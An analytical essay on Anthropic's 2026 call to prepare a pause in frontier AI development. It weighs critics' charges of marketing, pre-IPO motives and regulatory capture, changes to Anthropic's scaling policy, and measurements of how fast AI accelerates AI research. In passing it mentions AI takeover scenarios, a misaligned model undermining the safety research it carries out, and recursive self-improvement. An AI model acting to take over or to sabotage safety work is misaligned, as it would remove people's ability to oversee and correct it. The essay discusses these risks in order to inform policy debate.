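Faster progress still does not by itself mean that people will lose control of AI, but the evidence from late 2026 undermines the stronger claim that they can count on keeping it.

### Resilience and the option to pause

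Even someone who finds Christiano far too pessimistic could support preparing for a pause. Resilience takes time to build, and Anthropic wants a slowdown partly so that society can keep up with the technology. If capable models will be widely available, as Kapoor and colleagues expect, society will need stronger defences whether or not anyone pauses. Preparing for a pause and building resilience compete for money and political attention, but they are compatible.

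However, resilience also has a limit. A society can recover from a cyberattack and learn from it because people are still in charge afterwards. A takeover of the kind Christiano described would remove that ability, so defences against it would have to work the first time. Sceptics who consider such an event very unlikely can still reasonably object to the downsides of preventing it, and the more powerful security state that Mueller fears is a serious one. Their objection is stronger against intrusive inspections or an immediate halt than against research into how a pause might work.

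Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models. If the original researchers start accepting the agents' papers, sceptics will lose one of their best reasons for thinking there is plenty of time.

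## The charge that the call is marketing or protects Anthropic's lead

Some critics think Anthropic issued its June warning to advertise Claude. Others think it did so to help sell its shares or to obtain rules that would shut out competitors. Each accusation rests on different evidence and could be true without the others, though people often combine them.

A commercial motive wouldn't settle whether the danger is real, because a company can profit from a correct warning. Motive still matters, because outsiders have to take both Anthropic's internal data and its conditional offer to pause largely on trust. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the essay, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

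### Whether the warning advertises Claude

Before the essay appeared, Sam Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" and likened it to playing up a risk before selling the solution, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Altman runs Anthropic's closest competitor, so he has an interest of his own. Gary Marcus, an academic known for criticising AI hype, called the essay a "bait and switch". He argued that its evidence mostly concerns coding tools that work under human supervision, while its warning concerns AI that improves itself without people.

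The charge that the call is marketing is plausible because the figures that make Claude look dangerous could also persuade software companies to subscribe. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months.

The critics' other main piece of evidence is the release of the Mythos model. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its ability to find software flaws. About 40 organisations received access, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. On 2 June Anthropic widened the group to about 150, including NATO. Calling a model too dangerous for the public makes it sound very capable, and the restriction gave large, influential customers access first. On 9 June, five days after the essay, the company released two stronger models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

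But withholding a model also means giving up sales, and the organisations with access could check Anthropic's claim about software flaws themselves. The essay also plays down some of its best numbers. It reports that engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024, then calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Frightening the public about a product is also a risky way to sell it. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using the two new models on 12 June, Anthropic objected that the capability that prompted the order was widely available elsewhere, including in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This objection is compatible with the essay, which was mainly about future systems, but it was awkward coming from a company that had just stressed how dangerous AI was becoming.

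Independent testing could largely settle the accusation of marketing. If outsiders found Anthropic's models much weaker than the company reported, advertising would be the best explanation for the difference. If they confirmed the reports, the accusation would be much less persuasive, because the essay would be accurate as well as good publicity.

### Whether the warning served the share offering

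Marcus also said that the two companies' talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meant to answer a public backlash against AI. An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, an AFP analysis from June, quoted him and reported that other critics saw the talk as a calculated attempt to win over investors. The campaign group Stop AI dismissed the companies' commitments as empty words.

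The best evidence for this accusation is the calendar.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Anthropic raises $65 billion from investors, who value it at $965 billion |
| 1 June | It confidentially files a draft registration for a share offering |
| 4 June | It publishes the essay |
| 26 October | It makes its offering document public |
| 19 November | Its shares begin trading |

Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion, beating the record SpaceX set in June, CBS News reported. The shares closed their first day 17% above the offering price, even though American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors had many reasons to buy, so the price is almost no evidence of the effect of an essay published five months earlier.

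The timing of the call is weaker evidence of a commercial motive than it looks, because Anthropic had promised on 7 May, more than three weeks before it filed for an offering, to publish more about how AI was speeding up its work. The promise doesn't rule out a commercial motive, since an offering takes months to prepare and Anthropic's executives presumably knew one was coming. OpenAI also filed for an offering and called for a possible slowdown in early June, but that doesn't settle the question either. The two companies might say similar things because both want to sell shares, or because both see the same trend in their laboratories.

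It is also unclear whether a call to slow down would please investors. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes safety as central to the company's brand but tells investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases. Safety can attract customers and still reduce profits. But a pause that depends on every rival agreeing threatens profits much less. The critics' strongest point is therefore that Anthropic could gain a reputation for restraint from an offer that nobody was likely to take up soon.

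Anthropic has accepted large commercial losses at least once. In February it refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic said in court that the restriction would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The researchers at Fudan treat this dispute as part of the company's brand-building, but the size of the expected losses counts against that interpretation.

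Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November, less than two weeks after its listing. This is evidence against the charge that the call for a slowdown was only a sales pitch for the shares, since a company with that motive would probably have lost interest once it had sold them. However, executives and employees still benefit from a high share price.

### What the offering document says about slowing down

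A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must publish a document describing its business and risks. Anthropic's is about 300 pages long, and 94 of those pages cover risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). One listed risk is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warns that its models increasingly carry out its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work.

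These warnings are poor evidence of sincerity, because companies list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. They are also poor evidence that Anthropic uses fear to sell shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from a close reading of the filing that the company was trying to sound as normal as possible. He thought the company played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

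Mowshowitz also found two statements that bear directly on a pause. The first is that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. The second is that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, which he calls "closing the loop", and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic therefore told investors that it had to build what the June essay warned about. This is consistent with the essay's argument that no company can safely stop alone, but it also gives Anthropic a strong financial reason to prefer that no pause happens.

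The company can still delay a particular model. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that Anthropic decides on development and release case by case, and that its assessments may lead it to postpone a release, restrict access or withhold a model from general use. Rohan Sharma, who works on international AI standards, asks who could insist on such a delay if it meant missing a revenue target. He suggests that boards of AI companies calculate how a 90-day delay would affect their cash, customers and pay before they approve a launch.

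Outside shareholders would find it hard to overrule a slowdown. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. A company controlled by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the board.

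The same arrangement makes it hard for outsiders to force a slowdown. Sharma points out that shareholders who want to enforce the trust's terms in court must together hold at least 10% of a specified class of votes for at least a year. Whether Anthropic slows down therefore depends mainly on its founders and the trustees, so the accusation about motive is largely about them.

### What Anthropic dropped from its safety policy in February

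Anthropic's defenders reply that it argued for restraint long before it was rich. In September 2023 it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised a pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Investors valued the company at around $4 billion at the time, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical article in the newsletter Tech Trenches. By May 2026 its valuation was about 240 times as high, and it had dropped the promise to pause.

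News reports described the promise Anthropic dropped as a guarantee never to train a model without adequate safety measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 24 February, describes it more exactly as a commitment to reduce the risks of the company's own models to acceptable levels, whether or not other developers did the same. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the recommendations.

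The division matters most for AI that can do AI research. Anthropic's threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It recommends that every frontier developer with such a model make a strong argument that the model has no dangerous goals and that even the most capable governments could not steal it and use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promises to do less than this if it acts alone. It will log and analyse all its critical development work, run ambitious security projects, test its models' behaviour and publish what it finds. It says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

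Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also added regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was never absolute. A footnote in the first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct the many people who nevertheless believed the promise was binding.

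Anthropic said it made the change because stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace, an argument it repeated in June. It also feared losing its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone", Nolan reported.

The policy replaced the general promise with two narrower ones about delay. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good. The July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

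Neither promise is likely to bind Anthropic often. The first applies only if Anthropic has a comfortable lead, and a company a few months ahead of its rivals would not have one. The second applies only if every competitor is already careful, which is when a promise is least needed.

The revision weakens the claim that Anthropic's early promises prove its sincerity, because the 2023 promise was easy to keep while no model was near the dangerous thresholds, and the company withdrew it as it became harder to keep. But a company that cared mainly about looking responsible before a share offering would hardly have dropped its best-known safety promise three months before filing. Williams and Freund were negative about the change at first but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise Anthropic was unlikely to keep. They add that if the problem is that no company can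 act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

### Whether the warning invites rules that shut out competitors

The third accusation is David Sacks's charge that Anthropic's push for regulation is "regulatory capture". He has also accused the company of "fear-mongering". According to the Fudan analysis, Sacks responded to the June proposal by saying that Anthropic was comparing AI to nuclear weapons while continuing to build it, to get the government to step in and protect its position. He thought the real target was cheaper open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has made similar arguments.

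The economics behind the charge are sound, because rules can help a large company even when it has to obey them too. Suppose that testing and paperwork cost every developer $50 million a year. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate the rules would cost it less than 0.1% of its annual revenue. A start-up with annual revenue of $100 million would have to spend half of it.

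Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reached a similar view of Anthropic's interests from the opposite political direction. He was replying to Amodei's September proposals for outside evaluators inside every frontier lab, common rules for labs in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions first, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". He argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way.

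Much of Karpf's criticism concerns the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the law requires it. He argues that evaluators at Anthropic would either earn far less than its staff and want to join the company, or be paid by people invested in it. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

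This is a good argument that voluntary monitoring would be weak, but weak monitoring would hardly shut out competitors. The argument supports a different complaint, that Anthropic wants to look regulated without being restrained. Sacks and Karpf are both suspicious of Anthropic's motives, but Sacks opposes the regulation Anthropic seeks, while Karpf wants governments to regulate AI more forcefully without letting the industry design the rules. Accepting that Anthropic is self-interested therefore doesn't settle which of them is right.

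In its February policy, Anthropic says that regulators should try to "spare smaller AI developers from unnecessary compliance burden". It says this only in a footnote, but it counts against the simplest form of the charge, because a company that wanted to crush small rivals would apply the same requirements to everyone. Such relief would not protect a well-funded laboratory that was catching up, or a large company that gives its models away.

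### Who would gain from a pause, a licence or no rule

Anthropic's interest in a pause depends on the kind of pause. The table compares the likely effects of a pause by all the leading labs, a rule that developers need a licence to release powerful models, and no rule.

| | Anthropic | Close rivals | Smaller developers | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause by all leading labs | Growth slows; its lead may last or disappear, depending on the terms | Growth slows; they may or may not be able to catch up | Gain ground if exempt | More time for safety research, but later benefits |
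| Licensing | Can easily afford the cost, but a regulator could refuse a model | Much the same | Heaviest cost for their size, unless exempt | An outside check on models, perhaps with less choice |
| No rule | Free to extend its lead, under pressure to keep racing | Free to overtake | Easiest entry | Fastest benefits and the least protection |

Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the market to protect its position, or to slow its competitors and make room for its own work. The essay gives his suspicion some support. It warns that a developer who continues while others pause "could inherit the lead", so a pause that covered everyone would presumably keep developers in their current order.

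The opposite view is that the leader would lose the most from a pause. Morningstar reported that Anthropic was expected to seek a valuation of $2 trillion, about 31 times its annualised revenue in July. Investors would pay that much only if they expected enormous growth, much of which would have to come from better models. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute, against $131 billion in hand. During a pause, Anthropic could use some of those chips to serve customers, but it would still have to pay for them while the growth meant to cover the bills slowed.

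Both views can be right about different pauses, since a pause that slows the frontier can either preserve the leader's advantage or remove it. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If all the leading labs stop training on the same day, Anthropic keeps that lead for as long as the pause lasts. If they instead agree not to exceed the level of today's best model, the rival can keep training and catch up in about six months.

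The June essay leans towards the first arrangement for close rivals, since it calls for labs at or near the frontier to stop "under the same conditions". It sets no requirements for developers further behind, who could keep improving until they reached the frontier. If Anthropic came to support a ceiling that let its closest competitors catch up, it would be hard to argue that the company wanted a pause to protect its lead.

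## How fast AI is speeding up its own development

A laboratory can write eight times as much code without improving its models eight times as fast. Most of the June essay's figures measure how much work Anthropic's staff and its AI do, but the case for preparing a pause depends on how much sooner more capable models arrive. Estimating that from the amount of work requires assumptions about how useful the extra work is and what else slows research down, and informed people have made very different ones.

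### How much code Claude writes

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company previewed Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run programs. Anthropic's leaders had publicly put the figure at 90% or more. Favaro and Clark explain that the leaders were also counting scripts and experimental code. They say the 80% figure is also conservative because Anthropic's tracing software misses some of Claude's work, and because the lines not attributed to Claude include some that other programs generated automatically.

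The amount of code each engineer produces is more informative about speed than the share Claude writes. If engineers spent as long instructing Claude and checking its code as they once spent typing, that share could reach 100% with no gain in speed. Favaro and Clark write that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but their introduction gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025. These cannot both be exact, because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and rose during 2025, so an average that included 2025 would be higher than the 2024 level.

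The flat years are the more sensible baseline, and Kwa (2026) uses them in an analysis of the eightfold figure. Thomas Kwa is a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models. He treats the figure as an average per active contributor, which a few very prolific people could raise even if the typical engineer's output changed little. He also notes that the figure rose steeply, from 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and then 8. Anthropic reported in its offering document, made public in October, that code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level and that Claude's share of code contributions in September was over 90%.

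Anthropic has less evidence about the quality of this code. Many of its staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May. The company also checked past failures of its claude.ai website and found that an automated review by Claude would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. Favaro and Clark do not say how many false alarms the review would have raised, which engineers would have had to spend time checking.

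Claude's 76% success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks is based on grading by a copy of Claude. The grader reads a record of each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. An automated grader can read far more sessions than people can, but it may miss the same mistakes as the model it is grading, and a session may count as a success because the user overlooked a mistake. The mix of tasks also changes from month to month. But the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, and these weaknesses would have to have grown a great deal in that time to explain the rise. Much of the improvement is therefore probably real.

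### What lines of code miss

Amdahl's law gives a first estimate of how much research speeds up when coding gets faster. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster. The same work then takes 1/2 + 1/16, or 9/16, of the original time, so the researcher works 16/9, or about 1.8, times as fast.

In this example the researcher does the same mix of work as before, only faster, and so writes just 1.8 times as much code. If the mix stayed the same, code output could rise eightfold only if coding had originally taken up at least seven-eighths of the job. Anthropic's staff must therefore have changed what they do. They may spend more of their time on code, accept longer code for the same purpose, or take on work they would once have skipped.

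Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to the task for four years. The fixes are worth whatever the company gains from having fewer errors, which may be much less than four years of an engineer's salary.

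Kwa allows for changes in the mix of work. In his simplest model, a researcher's output is

*output* = *code*^*a* × *other work*^(1 − *a*)

where *a* is the importance of code. If *a* is one half and AI gives no help with other work, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This is higher than the 1.8 from Amdahl's law because extra code can partly replace other work. A researcher who cannot decide which of two ideas is better, for instance, can now build and test both. Kwa found that the answer changed little when he varied how easily code could replace other work.

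Kwa also thinks a line of code may be worth less than it was. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per change when they could use AI. His central estimate is that coding tools alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Nate Rush replied that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has only about 2.5 times as much real code, and the argument no longer holds.

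Even when researchers become much more productive, the supply of chips limits how fast they can work. Kwa uses a rough formula suggested by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, in which the speed of AI progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. The table shows the results of both formulas under different assumptions about Anthropic's code, with *a* at one half and no change in compute.

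| Assumption | Useful code | Researcher's output | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is worth as much as before | 8× | 2.8× | 1.8× |
| AI code is 1.83 times as long, the midpoint of METR's trial | 4.4× | 2.1× | 1.5× |
| AI code is 1.5 times as long and half of it is worthless | 2.7× | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| Anthropic's third-quarter figure, taken at face value | 45× | 6.7× | 2.8× |

The eightfold increase in code is therefore compatible with overall progress that is 30% to 80% faster, even if both formulas are right. The jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter is harder to interpret because Anthropic may have counted code differently in the offering document, and much of the new code may be for products, not research. As code becomes almost effortless to produce, its quantity also becomes a worse measure of progress.

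### What Anthropic's staff think AI adds

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people across its research teams to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI model. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only projects they would have been working on anyway, so it excluded the optional work that inflates the code count. But respondents had to guess how long those projects would have taken without AI, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

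The 2025 trial gives good reason to distrust such guesses. METR randomly decided which of the developers' real tasks they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. AI has improved greatly since then, and Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to inexperience with the tools, which does not apply to Anthropic's staff. The trial is therefore poor evidence that AI slows anyone down in 2026, but it is much better evidence that skilled people can misjudge even whether AI speeds up their own work or slows it down.

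METR (2026) made a similar criticism in May of a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. The March poll had the same basic weakness. It recorded opinions about productivity rather than measuring it, so it deserved a smaller role in the June essay.

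Even if the staff were right, it would still be unclear how much faster AI was progressing, because estimates of the productivity gain needed to double overall progress range from about 3.5-fold to 40-fold.

- Greenblatt's formula implies that researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast.
- Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about 5 times, and attributes a figure of around 8 to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.
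- Anthropic estimated that the gain would have to be roughly ten times what it had observed, or about 40 times.

If the lowest of these estimates is right, a fourfold productivity gain would already have more than doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take a fortyfold gain, which would have left the company far short. Redwood Research doubted that figure, and also doubted that staff were four times as productive. Its doubt about the fortyfold figure now looks justified, since later estimates put Anthropic close to a doubling within months.

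### Tests of research work

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still producing correct results. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

The figure of 52 depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. The comparison between models is more useful because they all started with the same code. Their lead over people is less certain, since someone with several weeks might do much better than 4. The test also has a fixed goal and an automatic score, and this kind of work is the easiest for AI.

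The agents that closed 97% of a performance gap had more freedom, although they too were trying to raise a score. Two human researchers closed 23% of the same gap. The agents used 800 hours of combined working time, while two people working a 40-hour week would have used 80. On that estimate, the people closed more of the gap per hour, though the last part of a gap is often the hardest to close. The agents' main advantages were that many could work in parallel and that each hour cost only about $22.

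In Anthropic's test of research judgement, Mythos Preview's suggested next step beat the researcher's 64% of the time in cases where the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Where the researcher had chosen well, models won only about 20% of the time. Favaro and Clark give the 64% figure in the main text and the 20% figure in a footnote.

Neither figure shows how the model would do in ordinary research, because Anthropic chose both sets of moments by how well the person had done. Researchers would have to go wrong at about two moments in three for the model's judgement to match theirs overall. If a share *w* of all moments were wrong turns, the model would win 0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*) of the time, which equals one half when *w* is about 0.68. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months on the same set of wrong turns is better evidence that models are improving than either figure is of how good they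 are.

By September, Anthropic was trying to measure its research as a whole instead of separate skills. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the work AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate is more useful to the public than a count of code, but Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and leading work under supervision falls short of doing it unaided.

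Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, extrapolated this growth in Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by the middle of 2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of that year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Such forecasts depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027, but a standard S-curve through the same points reaches it in October 2026.

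### The length of task AI can complete

Outsiders can follow AI's progress through METR's time horizons, which do not depend on any company's internal data. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large collection, most of it software work. It then gives the tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve has the form

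*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the chance that the agent succeeds, *t* is the time a person needs and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, and *h* is the agent's time horizon.

An agent with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks that take a person 27 hours, though it may work for much less time than that. If *b* were 1, a value chosen only for illustration, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 6 hours and 45 minutes, and 99% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. A company could accept frequent failures where mistakes are easy to detect, but not in work that nobody checks.

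In June, Favaro and Clark reported that time horizons were doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Their examples were Claude Opus 3, which could do four-minute tasks in March 2024; Claude Sonnet 3.7, which could do 90-minute tasks a year later; and Claude Opus 4.6, which could do 12-hour tasks a year after that. These examples would imply a doubling every 3.2 months, but three models from one company are a poor basis for estimating a trend.

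In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By the time of the June essay, Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, which METR said was near the upper limit of what it could measure, so METR added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used these tasks and found in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours.

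If the horizon doubles every seven months, it becomes 3.3 times as long in a year. If it doubles every four months, it becomes 8 times as long, and if every 3.6 months, about 10 times. The difference between the last two is small enough that a change of tasks could account for it, so the trend may not have sped up between June and November. The November result does show that the trend had not slowed, which weakens the case for an early stall.

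Some of the new tasks had no clear right answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the experiment in which agents wrote two unsuccessful research papers, was not surprised by the results and welcomed the more creative tests. Kinniment and colleagues still found that models were improving on work that is hard to score.

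Epoch AI found a similar divide when it checked whether progress had accelerated on several measures of AI capability. Progress had accelerated on three measures, which mostly covered programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no acceleration on another measure, which tested models without outside tools, but it had too little early data to be sure. Time horizons therefore track the areas where AI is improving fastest, which include much of AI research but not the choice of what to research.

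### An outside estimate of Anthropic's pace

The best evidence on overall speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks inside the company starting in August, together working the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time jobs. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, compute and staffing, including results for unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

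METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. The AP report that Scripps News published as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out that qualification in its opening, which said Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

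The public part of METR's case depends mainly on an index that combines scores from many tests. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that other reasonable ways to analyse the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to public tests than its rivals' are.

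Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, and AI would be multiplying that pace by about 1.7. This is close to the 1.8 in the top row of the table above, which Kwa's and Greenblatt's formulas produced from the code count in June. The agreement may be a coincidence, since both calculations rely on rough guesses and cover different months.

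The most serious problem is that outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of how quickly Anthropic's algorithms were improving. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster, which is a legitimate concern for a company worried about a race. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed the removals and the dropped check, and also that one of its team members had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

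On balance, METR's conclusion deserves more trust than Anthropic's own figures. METR's staff saw the evidence and published results that were awkward for Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, they had not expected to find much acceleration. Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR's conclusion is more persuasive because it went against these expectations.

Anthropic's own statements also shifted toward a larger speedup. In April it said that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. In August its public risk report described a significant speedup, but one of less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.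 METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

The difference of 0.03 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a doubling of the pace of progress as the threshold for stricter measures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it. Whether it has depends partly on the period used for comparison, because Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with that of 2018 to 2024, while METR compared it with a later period.

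Companies have begun to publish their models' pretraining loss, a measure that is harder to dispute. During pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the piece that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's losses since GPT-3.5. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with Anthropic's losses, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Loss has fallen over time at both companies.

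Loss measures the model directly, without a choice of tasks or a human judge. But as Kaplan acknowledges, it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make its models much better at AI research while their loss stayed the same. A falling loss also doesn't indicate whether people, AI or more chips caused it.

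### How close this is to recursive self-improvement

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon. An AI that designs its own successor would have to make these contributions routinely. It would also have to devise good tests of that successor, the task at which the models in METR's November report failed completely. By the strict definition, recursive self-improvement had not begun by late 2026.

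It is less clear what would happen if AI did take over the remaining work. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up AI research, writes that METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will automate its own development sooner than he had believed, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating.

Davidson divides the feedback into three steps. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Recent progress suggests that the first step is much stronger than he had thought. The second is less certain because experiments need chips as well as labour. Anthropic has roughly doubled its speed without being held back by a shortage of chips, so he rejects the view that such a shortage would cancel out nearly all the benefit of extra labour. But it could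 still become a limit later, as more labour has to share the same number of chips. He thinks the third step is a little stronger than he had believed, and concludes that things "could go either way".

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed much of the supporting analysis. A year is also short compared with the period that matters for an international agreement. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in *When AI Builds AI* that existing evidence is too thin to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. CSET wants companies to release better data, since the public now depends almost entirely on what they volunteer.

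The evidence therefore supports Anthropic's claim that AI is substantially speeding up its own development, at least at one company and on tasks with clear answers. It gives much weaker support to the forecast that AI will soon run the whole process, and it cannot settle whether runaway acceleration would follow. A pause may be worth preparing even without runaway acceleration. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast in that case. At that speed, three years of negotiations would span as much AI development as six to nine years at the old pace.

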